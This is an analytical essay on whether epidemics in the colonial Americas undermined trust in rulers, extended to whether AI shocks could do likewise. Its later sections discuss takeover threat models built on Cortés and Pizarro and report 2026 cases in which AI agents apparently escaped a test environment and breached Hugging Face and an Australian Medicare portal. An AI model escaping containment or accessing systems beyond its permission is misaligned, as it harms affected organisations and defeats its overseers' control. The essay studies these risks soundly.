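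Altitude could have affected infection directly, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of colonial rule. Jones cites other comparisons that come closer. The Maya of Lamanai, whom the Spaniards colonised heavily, died at a higher rate than the more isolated Maya of Tipu. Hawaiians suffered more than Samoans, and Stephen Kunitz traced the difference to how Europeans seized land on the two groups of islands. But in these cases too, more colonists could have meant more infection as well as more hardship. Jones concedes that almost all the losses were enormous, and that either a shared genetic vulnerability or a shared experience of hunger and disruption is a defensible explanation.

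*Beyond Germs* (Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund, 2015), a collection of essays on North America, puts more weight on genocide, forced labour and displacement. According to the publisher's description, reprinted by Birchbark Books, war, enslavement and the seizure of land combined with germs to cause epidemics and make them deadlier. Decker (2017), in *Devastation beyond germs*, summarises the argument more modestly as the claim that the "virgin soil" hypothesis, that people died because the diseases were new to them, does not explain depopulation by itself.

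Another description of *Beyond Germs* presents it as certain that a generation of scholars "significantly overemphasized disease". That certainty is hard to justify, because the same description calls the evidence for Indigenous communities slim and problematic. If nobody knows how many people died, it is difficult to say what share of the deaths historians should have attributed to war.

Joint causes also make it harder to attribute a ruler's loss of authority to disease. A ruler who could not stop an epidemic often could not stop slave raids or labour drafts either, and his people may have abandoned him for any of these failures. In the Andes, the mines and the famine are at least as likely as disease to have started Taki Onqoy. Armies were a greater threat than an earlier epidemic to the Cherokee towns that burned in the war of 1759–61.

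In two places, though, an epidemic came largely by itself. The disease of 1616–19 emptied villages in New England before any English colony existed there. Smallpox spread through Tenochtitlan when no living Spaniard remained in the city. Neither epidemic led the survivors to abandon their leaders.

Jones suggests that people in Tenochtitlan might have coped better if smallpox had struck after Cortés's first retreat instead of during the siege. McCaa dates the epidemic to the autumn of 1520 and the siege to the following year, so this is roughly what happened. The actual events therefore support Jones's point better than his hypothetical does, because the Mexica had several months to recover and then held out against the siege for almost three months.

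### The Ghost Dances

Some peoples responded to their losses by following prophets who promised to reverse them. The leaders of Taki Onqoy promised that the huacas would win, and Quautlatas promised the Tepehuan that their dead warriors would rise. In a review of *We Shall Live Again*, Dobyns (1986) adds movements among Iroquoian-speaking peoples during the epidemics of the 1630s and counts the Pueblo Revolt of 1680, against Spanish rule in New Mexico, as a movement of the same type.

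Two later movements allow a statistical test. Wodziwob, a Northern Paiute, started the first Ghost Dance in Nevada in 1870, and Wovoka, another Paiute, started the second in 1889, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *The Ghost Dance Timeline*. Both taught that people could bring their dead back to life by dancing. Wodziwob already had a reputation as a healer, and New World Encyclopedia's *Ghost Dance* dates a typhoid epidemic among his people to 1867. If that is right, an established healer gained followers soon after an epidemic, when the simple failed-protection hypothesis predicts he would have lost them.

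In *Demographic Antecedents of Tribal Participation in the 1870 Ghost Dance Movement* (1982), the sociologist Russell Thornton asked whether peoples that had lost more members were more likely to perform the first Ghost Dance. He identified 103 peoples who had heard of it, of whom 82 performed it at least once.

For 64 peoples he could compare population in the 1850s and the 1870s. Of the 41 that had lost half or more of their members, 33 took part (80 percent). Of the 23 that had lost less, 12 did (52 percent). Thornton measured this with a statistic called Q, which runs from −1 to +1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. It takes the pairs of numbers that agree with the hypothesis (33 danced after heavy losses, 11 stayed out after lighter ones) and those that disagree (12 and 8), and compares their products:

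Q = (33 × 11 − 12 × 8) / (33 × 11 + 12 × 8) = 0.58

In his earlier study of the 1890 Ghost Dance, he found a value of 0.63. But in 1870, population losses since first contact with Europeans made no difference to whether a people took part. About 73 percent of the peoples that had lost four-fifths or more joined the dance, as did 74 percent of the others.

Size had a stronger effect than either. Fifty of the 54 peoples with 200 members or fewer danced, compared with 32 of the 49 larger ones. Thornton reasons that small peoples had the most cause to fear disappearing. This is plausible, but it may also have taken less persuasion to hold a dance in a small community.

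Recent losses seemed to matter only among the small peoples. Twenty of the 22 small peoples with heavy losses took part, compared with two of the four with lighter losses. Thornton reports this difference as statistically significant, but the group with lighter losses includes only four peoples. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives a probability of about 10 percent that chance would produce a difference this large.

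Among the larger peoples, 23 of the 28 that first met Europeans in 1800 or later took part, but only 9 of the 20 with earlier contact did. Thornton suggests that peoples still fairly large after a long decline may have felt reassured that they would survive. Geography may also explain the difference. Seven of the peoples that stayed out, including the Chumash, Gabrielino and Luiseño, lived in southern California, far from Wodziwob's country, and had met Spaniards before 1800. Thornton's tables do not separate the effect of early contact from that of location.

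Thornton's population figures are also rough. Many of those for the 1850s are his own estimates, and the declines include people whom settlers killed or drove away. Dobyns found further problems when Thornton extended the work into a book. For the 1890 dance, Thornton had counted some single Pueblo towns, such as Acoma, alongside whole language groups, such as the Keresan speakers, to which Acoma belongs. When Dobyns recounted the Pueblos consistently, the number of cases in one comparison rose from 73 to 91, and Thornton's clearest correlation became stronger. Dobyns still distrusted the population figures, most of which came from a 1928 publication by James Mooney.

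Thornton argues that taking part in the Ghost Dances led some peoples' populations to recover. Dobyns explains the recovery better by noting that Native populations generally began to grow again between the 1890s and the 1910s, so almost any movement shortly before then would seem to have worked. By contrast, after the Pueblo Revolt of 1680, the Zuni gathered from six towns into one and had only 664 recorded inhabitants around 1760.

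Thornton's results are fair evidence that recent population losses helped prophets find followers. They do not show whether those followers had stopped trusting their chiefs and healers, because he measured only whether a people took part in the Ghost Dance.

### Epidemics and trust in modern surveys

Survey researchers can ask people directly whom they trust. In *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024) tested the idea that people form lasting political attitudes between the ages of 18 and 25 by comparing people who had lived through epidemics at that age with people who had not. Aksoy and colleagues wrote in a 2020 column that the answers came from the Gallup World Polls of 2006 to 2018, and that the effect on trust was strongest in democracies.

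LSE's *The Political Scar of Epidemics* reports that people with the highest exposure to epidemics were 7.2 percentage points less likely than people with none to have confidence in the honesty of elections. They were also 5.1 points less likely to have confidence in the national government and 6.2 points less likely to approve of its leader's performance. The effects lasted at least twenty years. Because these figures compare the two extremes, the effects of ordinary exposure would be smaller.

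This study gives the best statistical support for the failed-protection hypothesis. Exposure lowered trust in governments, political leaders and public health systems, but generally not in other institutions or other people. The loss was greatest where governments were weak, and Eichengreen and colleagues confirmed that weak governments were slower to act against COVID-19. People seem to have blamed those whose job was to protect them. But the loss of trust was also associated with lower incomes and unemployment later in life, so some of it may have been a reaction to hardship, which would be closer to a direct loss.

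Because the method compares age groups, it would also mostly miss a loss of trust that affected young and old alike, which is the kind a collapse of authority would involve.

The Spanish flu of 1918–19 was much deadlier than most of the epidemics in those surveys. In *Epidemics and trust*, Aassve, Alfani and colleagues (2021) studied its effect on social trust, meaning trust in people in general. Nobody measured social trust at the time (*The impact of epidemics on generalised trust*, 2021), so the researchers inferred how much earlier generations had trusted others from the answers that migrants' descendants in the United States gave to the General Social Survey between 1978 and 2018. They concluded that the pandemic had lowered trust and that families had passed the distrust on.

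This is a long chain of inference. People who migrated may have been less trusting to begin with, and the pandemic overlapped with the end of the First World War, which could also have made people distrust one another. VoxEU's *pandemics and social capital* suggests that social disruption and general mistrust during the pandemic may have caused the decline. Guido Alfani, one of the researchers, told Bocconi University that a strong government response to COVID-19 might increase solidarity instead, though he called this highly hypothetical.

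The influenza study found that trust in other people fell after the 1918 pandemic, but the Gallup study found no such fall after the epidemics it covered. The studies used different measures and covered different epidemics, so both results could be right. The influenza result supports the mechanism in the first section's model of the undefended town, where people stayed at home because they doubted their neighbours. The Gallup study supports a loss of trust in leaders instead.

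Jeanet Bentzen's work on earthquakes is the strongest statistical evidence against the idea that disasters make people abandon their gods. *Acts of God?* (Bentzen 2019) combined surveys of individual religious belief with maps of natural disasters. In the design described in an earlier version, 600 to 850 districts from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study were compared only with others in the same country. The survey questions included how important God was in people's lives. People became more religious when an earthquake had recently struck nearby. The effect faded, but Bentzen found a lasting one among the children of immigrants.

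Bentzen adds in the 2017 version that the change came mainly from religious people becoming more religious, and less from conversion. This fits the Mexican towns of 1576, where Christian survivors took on more of the church's work, but not McNeill's account, in which disaster leads people to switch gods.

However, an earthquake ends too quickly for anyone to expect a priest to stop it. An epidemic lasts for months, so people can watch one remedy after another fail. Earthquakes also do not usually spare a group of foreigners with a different religion. Bentzen's results are therefore relevant to how people cope with loss, but much less so to selective mortality or competition between healers.

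### How far modern results apply

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about one person in twenty worldwide, even on the highest estimate of 100 million deaths. The Wendat lost around half their population in six years. No modern survey covers a society that lost even a third of its people in a few years, and we have no good reason to assume that the effect on trust grows in proportion to the death rate. Survivors might trust their leaders far less, or might cling to them because they had nobody else left.

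The effects in the surveys are also much smaller than the historical argument requires. In the invented town, 175 people were fit to fight and the wall needed 120. With a fall of 5.1 percentage points, the ruler would lose about nine defenders and still have easily enough to hold the wall. The wall would fall only if people badly overestimated how many of their neighbours had lost faith, and surveys of confidence in government do not measure that.

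Modern epidemics rarely kill a head of government, and they almost never kill the heirs and council as well. The surveys therefore cannot test the effect of losing leaders, which is the best-documented effect in the Americas. They also come from places where no invading army was waiting to appoint the next ruler, and where people who distrusted the government could skip an election without the government losing control of a town. Eichengreen and colleagues report a lasting loss of confidence in institutions that mostly kept working.

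The Gallup study's finding about whom people blame is the one most likely to apply to the earlier cases. Respondents mainly distrusted those responsible for protecting them, much as some Wampanoags turned from their powwows. But the respondents were judging their own governments and health services, whereas the Wendat and the Cayuse could accuse the foreigners living among them of causing the disease. That suspicion gave their own leaders an enemy to unite against.

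## Could shocks caused by AI undermine authority in the same way?

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three conquerors' campaigns to AI takeover, a future in which AI systems rather than people hold the real power. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop, had met people who assumed that a new AI system, starting in one laboratory with little money, would need godlike technology to overpower everyone else. He offered the conquerors as counterexamples. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannon than he did.

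Kokotajlo concluded that a small group can occasionally conquer a large region despite infighting, little knowledge of the place, and only somewhat better technology and cunning. An AI system might do the same with good software and propaganda. It might not have to fight humans directly, because a group of people with AI advisers could defeat its rivals and then find that the advisers had become the real rulers. He warned that he was not a historian and that the historical cases proved nothing about AI.

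In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". On this view, a would-be ruler has to offer a better focal point for people to rally around than his rivals do, and beat them in battle. He can start small, because each victory brings him allies for the next fight. The attack on Tenochtitlan in 1521 fits this description well. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 Indigenous allies.

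People who replied to the talk objected, much as Restall does, that Indigenous peoples were pursuing their own aims. They added that the Spaniards at first left local elites and tribute systems largely in place. On this view, the Tlaxcalans used Cortés as much as he used them. The equivalent for AI would be people handing power to an AI system because it helps them against other people.

Another critic argued that Cortés and Pizarro controlled far fewer people than the word "conquest" suggests. Kokotajlo answered that a people is conquered once it has lost its last realistic chance to drive the invaders out, even if the worst effects come a century later. He worries that people could likewise lose their chance to control AI well before they feel the consequences.

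### The objection about disease

Several readers objected that disease, not cunning, had defeated the Aztecs and the Incas. Kokotajlo replied that the Spanish victories would be almost as striking even if disease had already cut the enemy's strength by 90 percent. They would then show that a small force with slightly better technology could beat an enemy 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000 times.

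Matthew Barnett, one of these readers, thought a society that lost 90 percent of its people would lose far more than 90 percent of its power, because its chain of command would collapse. He added that people who knew nothing about germs might think their gods were punishing them and waste time blaming one another. This is close to McNeill's argument, but Barnett offered it only as a possibility.

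Kokotajlo then qualified his essay, adding that its conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew the qualification, saying that he had read three long history books and that his original claims were correct.

In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he had also written down forecasts before reading a nineteenth-century history of both conquests, and he scored them afterwards. He had given a 60 percent chance to finding evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control, for example by leading people to convert instead of rebelling. He scored this "somewhere between ambiguous and no", though he admitted he might have forgotten to look for it. He also concluded that Cortés would have had at least a 10 percent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 percent. Cortés had effectively ruled for months before the disease arrived,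 and it killed leaders among his allies too.

Kokotajlo based his result on one old history, which is a narrow basis, as a reader told him. Still, the result agrees with the Nahua evidence, which contains no sign that smallpox turned people towards the Spaniards' god.

But Kokotajlo was probably wrong to drop the condition of chaos and disruption altogether. By his own assessment, disease helped Pizarro by reducing the number of Inca troops and starting a civil war, which surely meets that condition. In Mexico, disease killed rulers, which let Cortés decide who succeeded them. Afonso had neither plague nor civil war to help him, but he was seizing ports, not trying to govern an empire. Kokotajlo had already made a better argument, that civil wars and unrest are common enough for an ambitious outsider to wait for one.

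### The analogy in five premises

Kokotajlo did not argue that AI would discredit governments as epidemics supposedly discredited priests. That argument has to be put together from his talk and McNeill's theory, and it needs five premises:

1. People obey an authority partly because they expect it to protect them.
2. A shock caused by AI shows everyone that it cannot.
3. The same shock spares or enriches some other party.
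4. That party offers relief on its own terms.
5. People accept the offer, and resistance falls without force.

The first three are a reconstruction from McNeill. The fourth resembles Kokotajlo's better focal point, and the AI advisers in his essay are one example of it. The fifth goes further than Kokotajlo did, since the conquerors he described also had to win battles, although he told a questioner that an AI takeover would mostly not be military.

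The other party could be an AI company, a government with better AI, or an AI system acting for itself. Only the last would be an AI takeover in Kokotajlo's sense, and it depends on extra assumptions. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later essay that uses the same comparison, lists some assumptions that may turn out to be false, including that developers fail to align AI systems with human aims and that several such systems compete.

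### The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare

In 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into computer systems. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that US senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation.

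The Australian case is a better test of the second premise because the victim was a government. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It saw aggregate statistics and file names that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

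The government did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, the company emailed a mailbox where the public can report security problems. Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

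So an AI agent showed that a government could not protect its own website, and the public learned of it. But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, could blame OpenAI. He called the breach unacceptable, said the company had taken "way too long" to report it, and complained directly to its chief executive, Sam Altman. His government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. According to Information Age, the breach also strengthened the case for an AI safety law, which the government plans to introduce in 2027.

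The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that the government also used the breach to justify joining more than twenty other countries in calling for control of the most advanced AI models. Albanese used a failure of protection to ask for more authority. Leaders in the Americas could do something similar when their people blamed foreigners for a disease. Analysts still said Albanese's government had been slow to keep up with AI, and he accepted that the investigation should examine why its systems had missed the intrusion.

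The breach was also a small shock by Australian standards. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) also describes earlier data breaches, including one at the health insurer Medibank in 2022 that exposed the records of about 9.7 million people. Another, at the prescription service MediSecure, exposed the records of about 12.9 million people and helped push the company into administration. The Medicare breach was alarming mainly because an AI agent carried it out without being told to.

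### Polls before and after

Most of the growth in concern about AI in the United States came before these incidents became public. According to IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*, the Pew Research Center found that 37 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52 percent in 2023. The figure was 52 percent again in June 2026, before the public knew about either break-in. If such incidents destroy trust, surveys taken after they became public should show trust falling.

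*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026 that used random samples. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the wording. Four had finished by 19 July. Only the Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, from 9 to 13 October, came after both break-ins were public, and it cannot show whether opinion had changed because its question differed from those in the other surveys.

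That poll does show that people had come to expect such attacks. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. In a September poll that Roser cites, 73 percent said they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but people can worry about a threat they think is unlikely.

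Americans had little confidence in their government's handling of AI before and after the break-ins. In early May, 83 percent of registered voters did not trust Congress to regulate AI responsibly, though 58 percent wanted more federal regulation. These figures come from Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release by a consultancy that advises on technology and public opinion. According to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, 67 percent of respondents in the October Ipsos poll disapproved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and majorities in both parties said the government was doing too little to regulate it.

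In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56 percent of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26 percent approved (EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Because these figures cover only registered voters, about 18 percent of whom took neither side, they do not mean that he had regained support.

These polls support the first premise, since people evidently expect the government to protect them from AI and many think it is failing. They do not show a loss of legitimacy, because someone can disapprove of a president's AI policy and still accept his right to make it. Voters were using the existing political system to complain. iDNES.cz reported that in the weeks before the November elections, AI and data centres became important issues in close races in Ohio and Michigan, and that some Republican candidates distanced themselves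 from the administration's position.

The Australian surveys predate the news of the Medicare breach. In one that the country's privacy regulator released in late May, only 4 percent of respondents thought AI companies deserved their trust, according to Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it*. The pollster Roy Morgan had also just ranked OpenAI among the country's twenty least trusted companies for the first time, so OpenAI had little trust to lose there. It is unknown whether the breach reduced trust in the government.

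### Companies that people use but do not trust

The third premise fits AI companies only partly. They hope to profit from the technology whatever it does to other people, and some of their owners have become extremely rich. But the July attack harmed an AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI has had to answer to Australian ministers who are considering criminal charges. AI companies also depend on public goodwill in a way that Cortés did not. According to IPS Journal, OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, still spend more than they take in, and need customers, government contracts and building permits to justify their valuations.

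People also know who makes AI systems, and polls suggest they regard the companies with more suspicion than awe. In the May survey, 59 percent of American voters either trusted none of eight large technology companies to develop AI responsibly or were unsure which one they trusted most. In an opinion article, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, Johnson (2026) writes that most voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's interest. Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five people in Britain told the pollster YouGov they were not fans of the AI giants.

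The fourth premise has better support. When OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, it offered to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence, and it later said it was helping the affected organisations fix their weaknesses. This was reasonable, but it meant the government needed help from the company that had caused the problem. In early September, before OpenAI told Australia what had happened, the deputy prime minister flew to California to discuss working with Altman and other technology leaders on their newest models.

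Trump met technology leaders at the White House in September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. If companies offered relief on their own terms, it might look much like this. Polls over the next two months suggest that most Americans were not satisfied with it.

People can also rely on a company they distrust. About 10.5 million Australians use ChatGPT. In the October poll, 57 percent of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally. An AI company could therefore gain influence by becoming too useful to give up, as the Jesuits did with their grain stores.

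Being useful gives AI only limited authority, however. In the May survey, 60 percent of American voters said they used AI tools rarely or never. Even daily users can usually switch to a competing tool, whereas a Yaqui family in a famine could not choose between several missions with full granaries.

The fifth premise, that resistance falls, has little support so far. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres, and even more oppose them in their own communities. IPS Journal argues that distrust usually leads people to demand stricter rules, as they did for banks after the financial crisis of 2008. Distrust can even end the use of a technology, as when Germany closed its nuclear power plants after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. These examples are somewhat selective, but in both the public turned to the state for protection from an industry.

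Less reassuringly, the same article reports that the share of Americans who considered vaccination extremely important fell from 64 percent in 2001 to 40 percent in 2024. Many sceptics believed that regulators served the drug companies. If people came to think the same about AI regulators, a failure by the AI companies would discredit the government too. Trump's reliance on voluntary promises may make that more likely.

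### Persuasion and lost work

Kokotajlo included persuasion among the advantages an AI system might have, and there is now evidence for this. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Getting somebody to donate is much easier than getting them to abandon a government. Donating is also a private decision, whereas the defenders of the invented town stayed at home because of what they expected one another to do. An AI system trying to weaken a government might therefore not need to change anyone's opinion of that government. It could fill the places where people talk with false signs that everybody else had stopped supporting it. This is speculation, and the donation experiment did not test it.

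AI could also weaken trust more slowly, by taking people's jobs. In the October poll, 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Evidence from industrial robots suggests that such losses can change politics. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers elections in thirteen western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It reports that people whose jobs were more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties.

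Support for a radical party is an imperfect measure of distrust, and it does not necessarily weaken a state. The people who voted for these parties wanted different rulers, but they still expected an elected government to help them. In that respect they resemble the people of Cholula, who asked Cortés for new lords.

### Would governments still need people?

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse orders. If AI systems did most of this work, the government would have less reason to listen to its citizens, even without a sudden shock, a loss of trust or a change to its constitution.

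A ruler whose AI-controlled machines could defend his walls would not need to call on people to fight, and so would not need them to believe in his right to rule. The epidemics in the Americas offer almost no guidance on this possibility, because they made workers scarcer and harder to replace. Spaniards who wanted miners and Jesuits who wanted farmers depended on the Indigenous people who survived.

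Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect change to come much more slowly. They compare AI with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which took decades to change how people worked because organisations had to learn to use them. They think people can keep control of AI during that time, and that governments should focus on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it.

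The Medicare breach gives each side some support. The agent acted in a few hours, faster than any institution could respond, which fits poorly with the picture of slow change. But Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI systems can do from how quickly organisations come to depend on them, and the breach is evidence only about the first. The government could still investigate, complain and draft a law. A single breach is also little evidence for or against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since the dependence they fear would build up over years without any incident to investigate.

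Slow adoption would not necessarily prevent that outcome. An agency that replaces a few clerks with software every year may never face a moment when the public objects. But slow adoption does leave more time for elections and courts to intervene, if people notice what they are losing.

### How an AI shock would differ from an epidemic

The most obvious difference is the number of deaths. No deaths have been reported from the break-ins at Hugging Face or Medicare. Most Australians could read about the statistics portal and then forget it, whereas a family that had buried several relatives in an epidemic could not avoid asking whether its leaders had failed.

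A future AI shock could be far deadlier. Barnett thought that if disease had been the main cause of the conquests, researchers should worry less about cunning AI systems and more about whether AI could help to create a pandemic. He has a point, but such a pandemic would first cause direct losses, so it would again be hard to attribute any collapse of authority that followed to lost belief.

People today are also better able to find the cause than the doctors of 1576 were. In the Medicare case, OpenAI itself identified the agent and reported what it had done. But Australia learned this only because the company searched its own records and chose to send an email. The Wendat councils were in a somewhat similar position when they pressed Brébeuf to confess, because they too thought only the suspects knew what had happened. Australian experts have called for rules that force companies to report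 breaches quickly. Such rules would make governments less dependent on companies choosing to come forward.

AI has caused nothing like the deaths of office-holders in the epidemics. A modern minister has deputies and written files, and an election or a party can supply a successor. Governments could still make themselves vulnerable to a similar loss of knowledge. If an agency dismissed the staff who knew how to do its work without AI, and the system then failed, the agency would lack their knowledge almost as completely as a town whose elders had died.

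News also travels much faster now, so doubt could spread more quickly than it did in the Americas. Australians, for example, heard about the Medicare breach from their prime minister, who was in New York. Faster news could also stop a false impression of a government's support from growing, because people can learn from polls, elections and public meetings how many of their neighbours still support it, which the invented town's defenders could not do.
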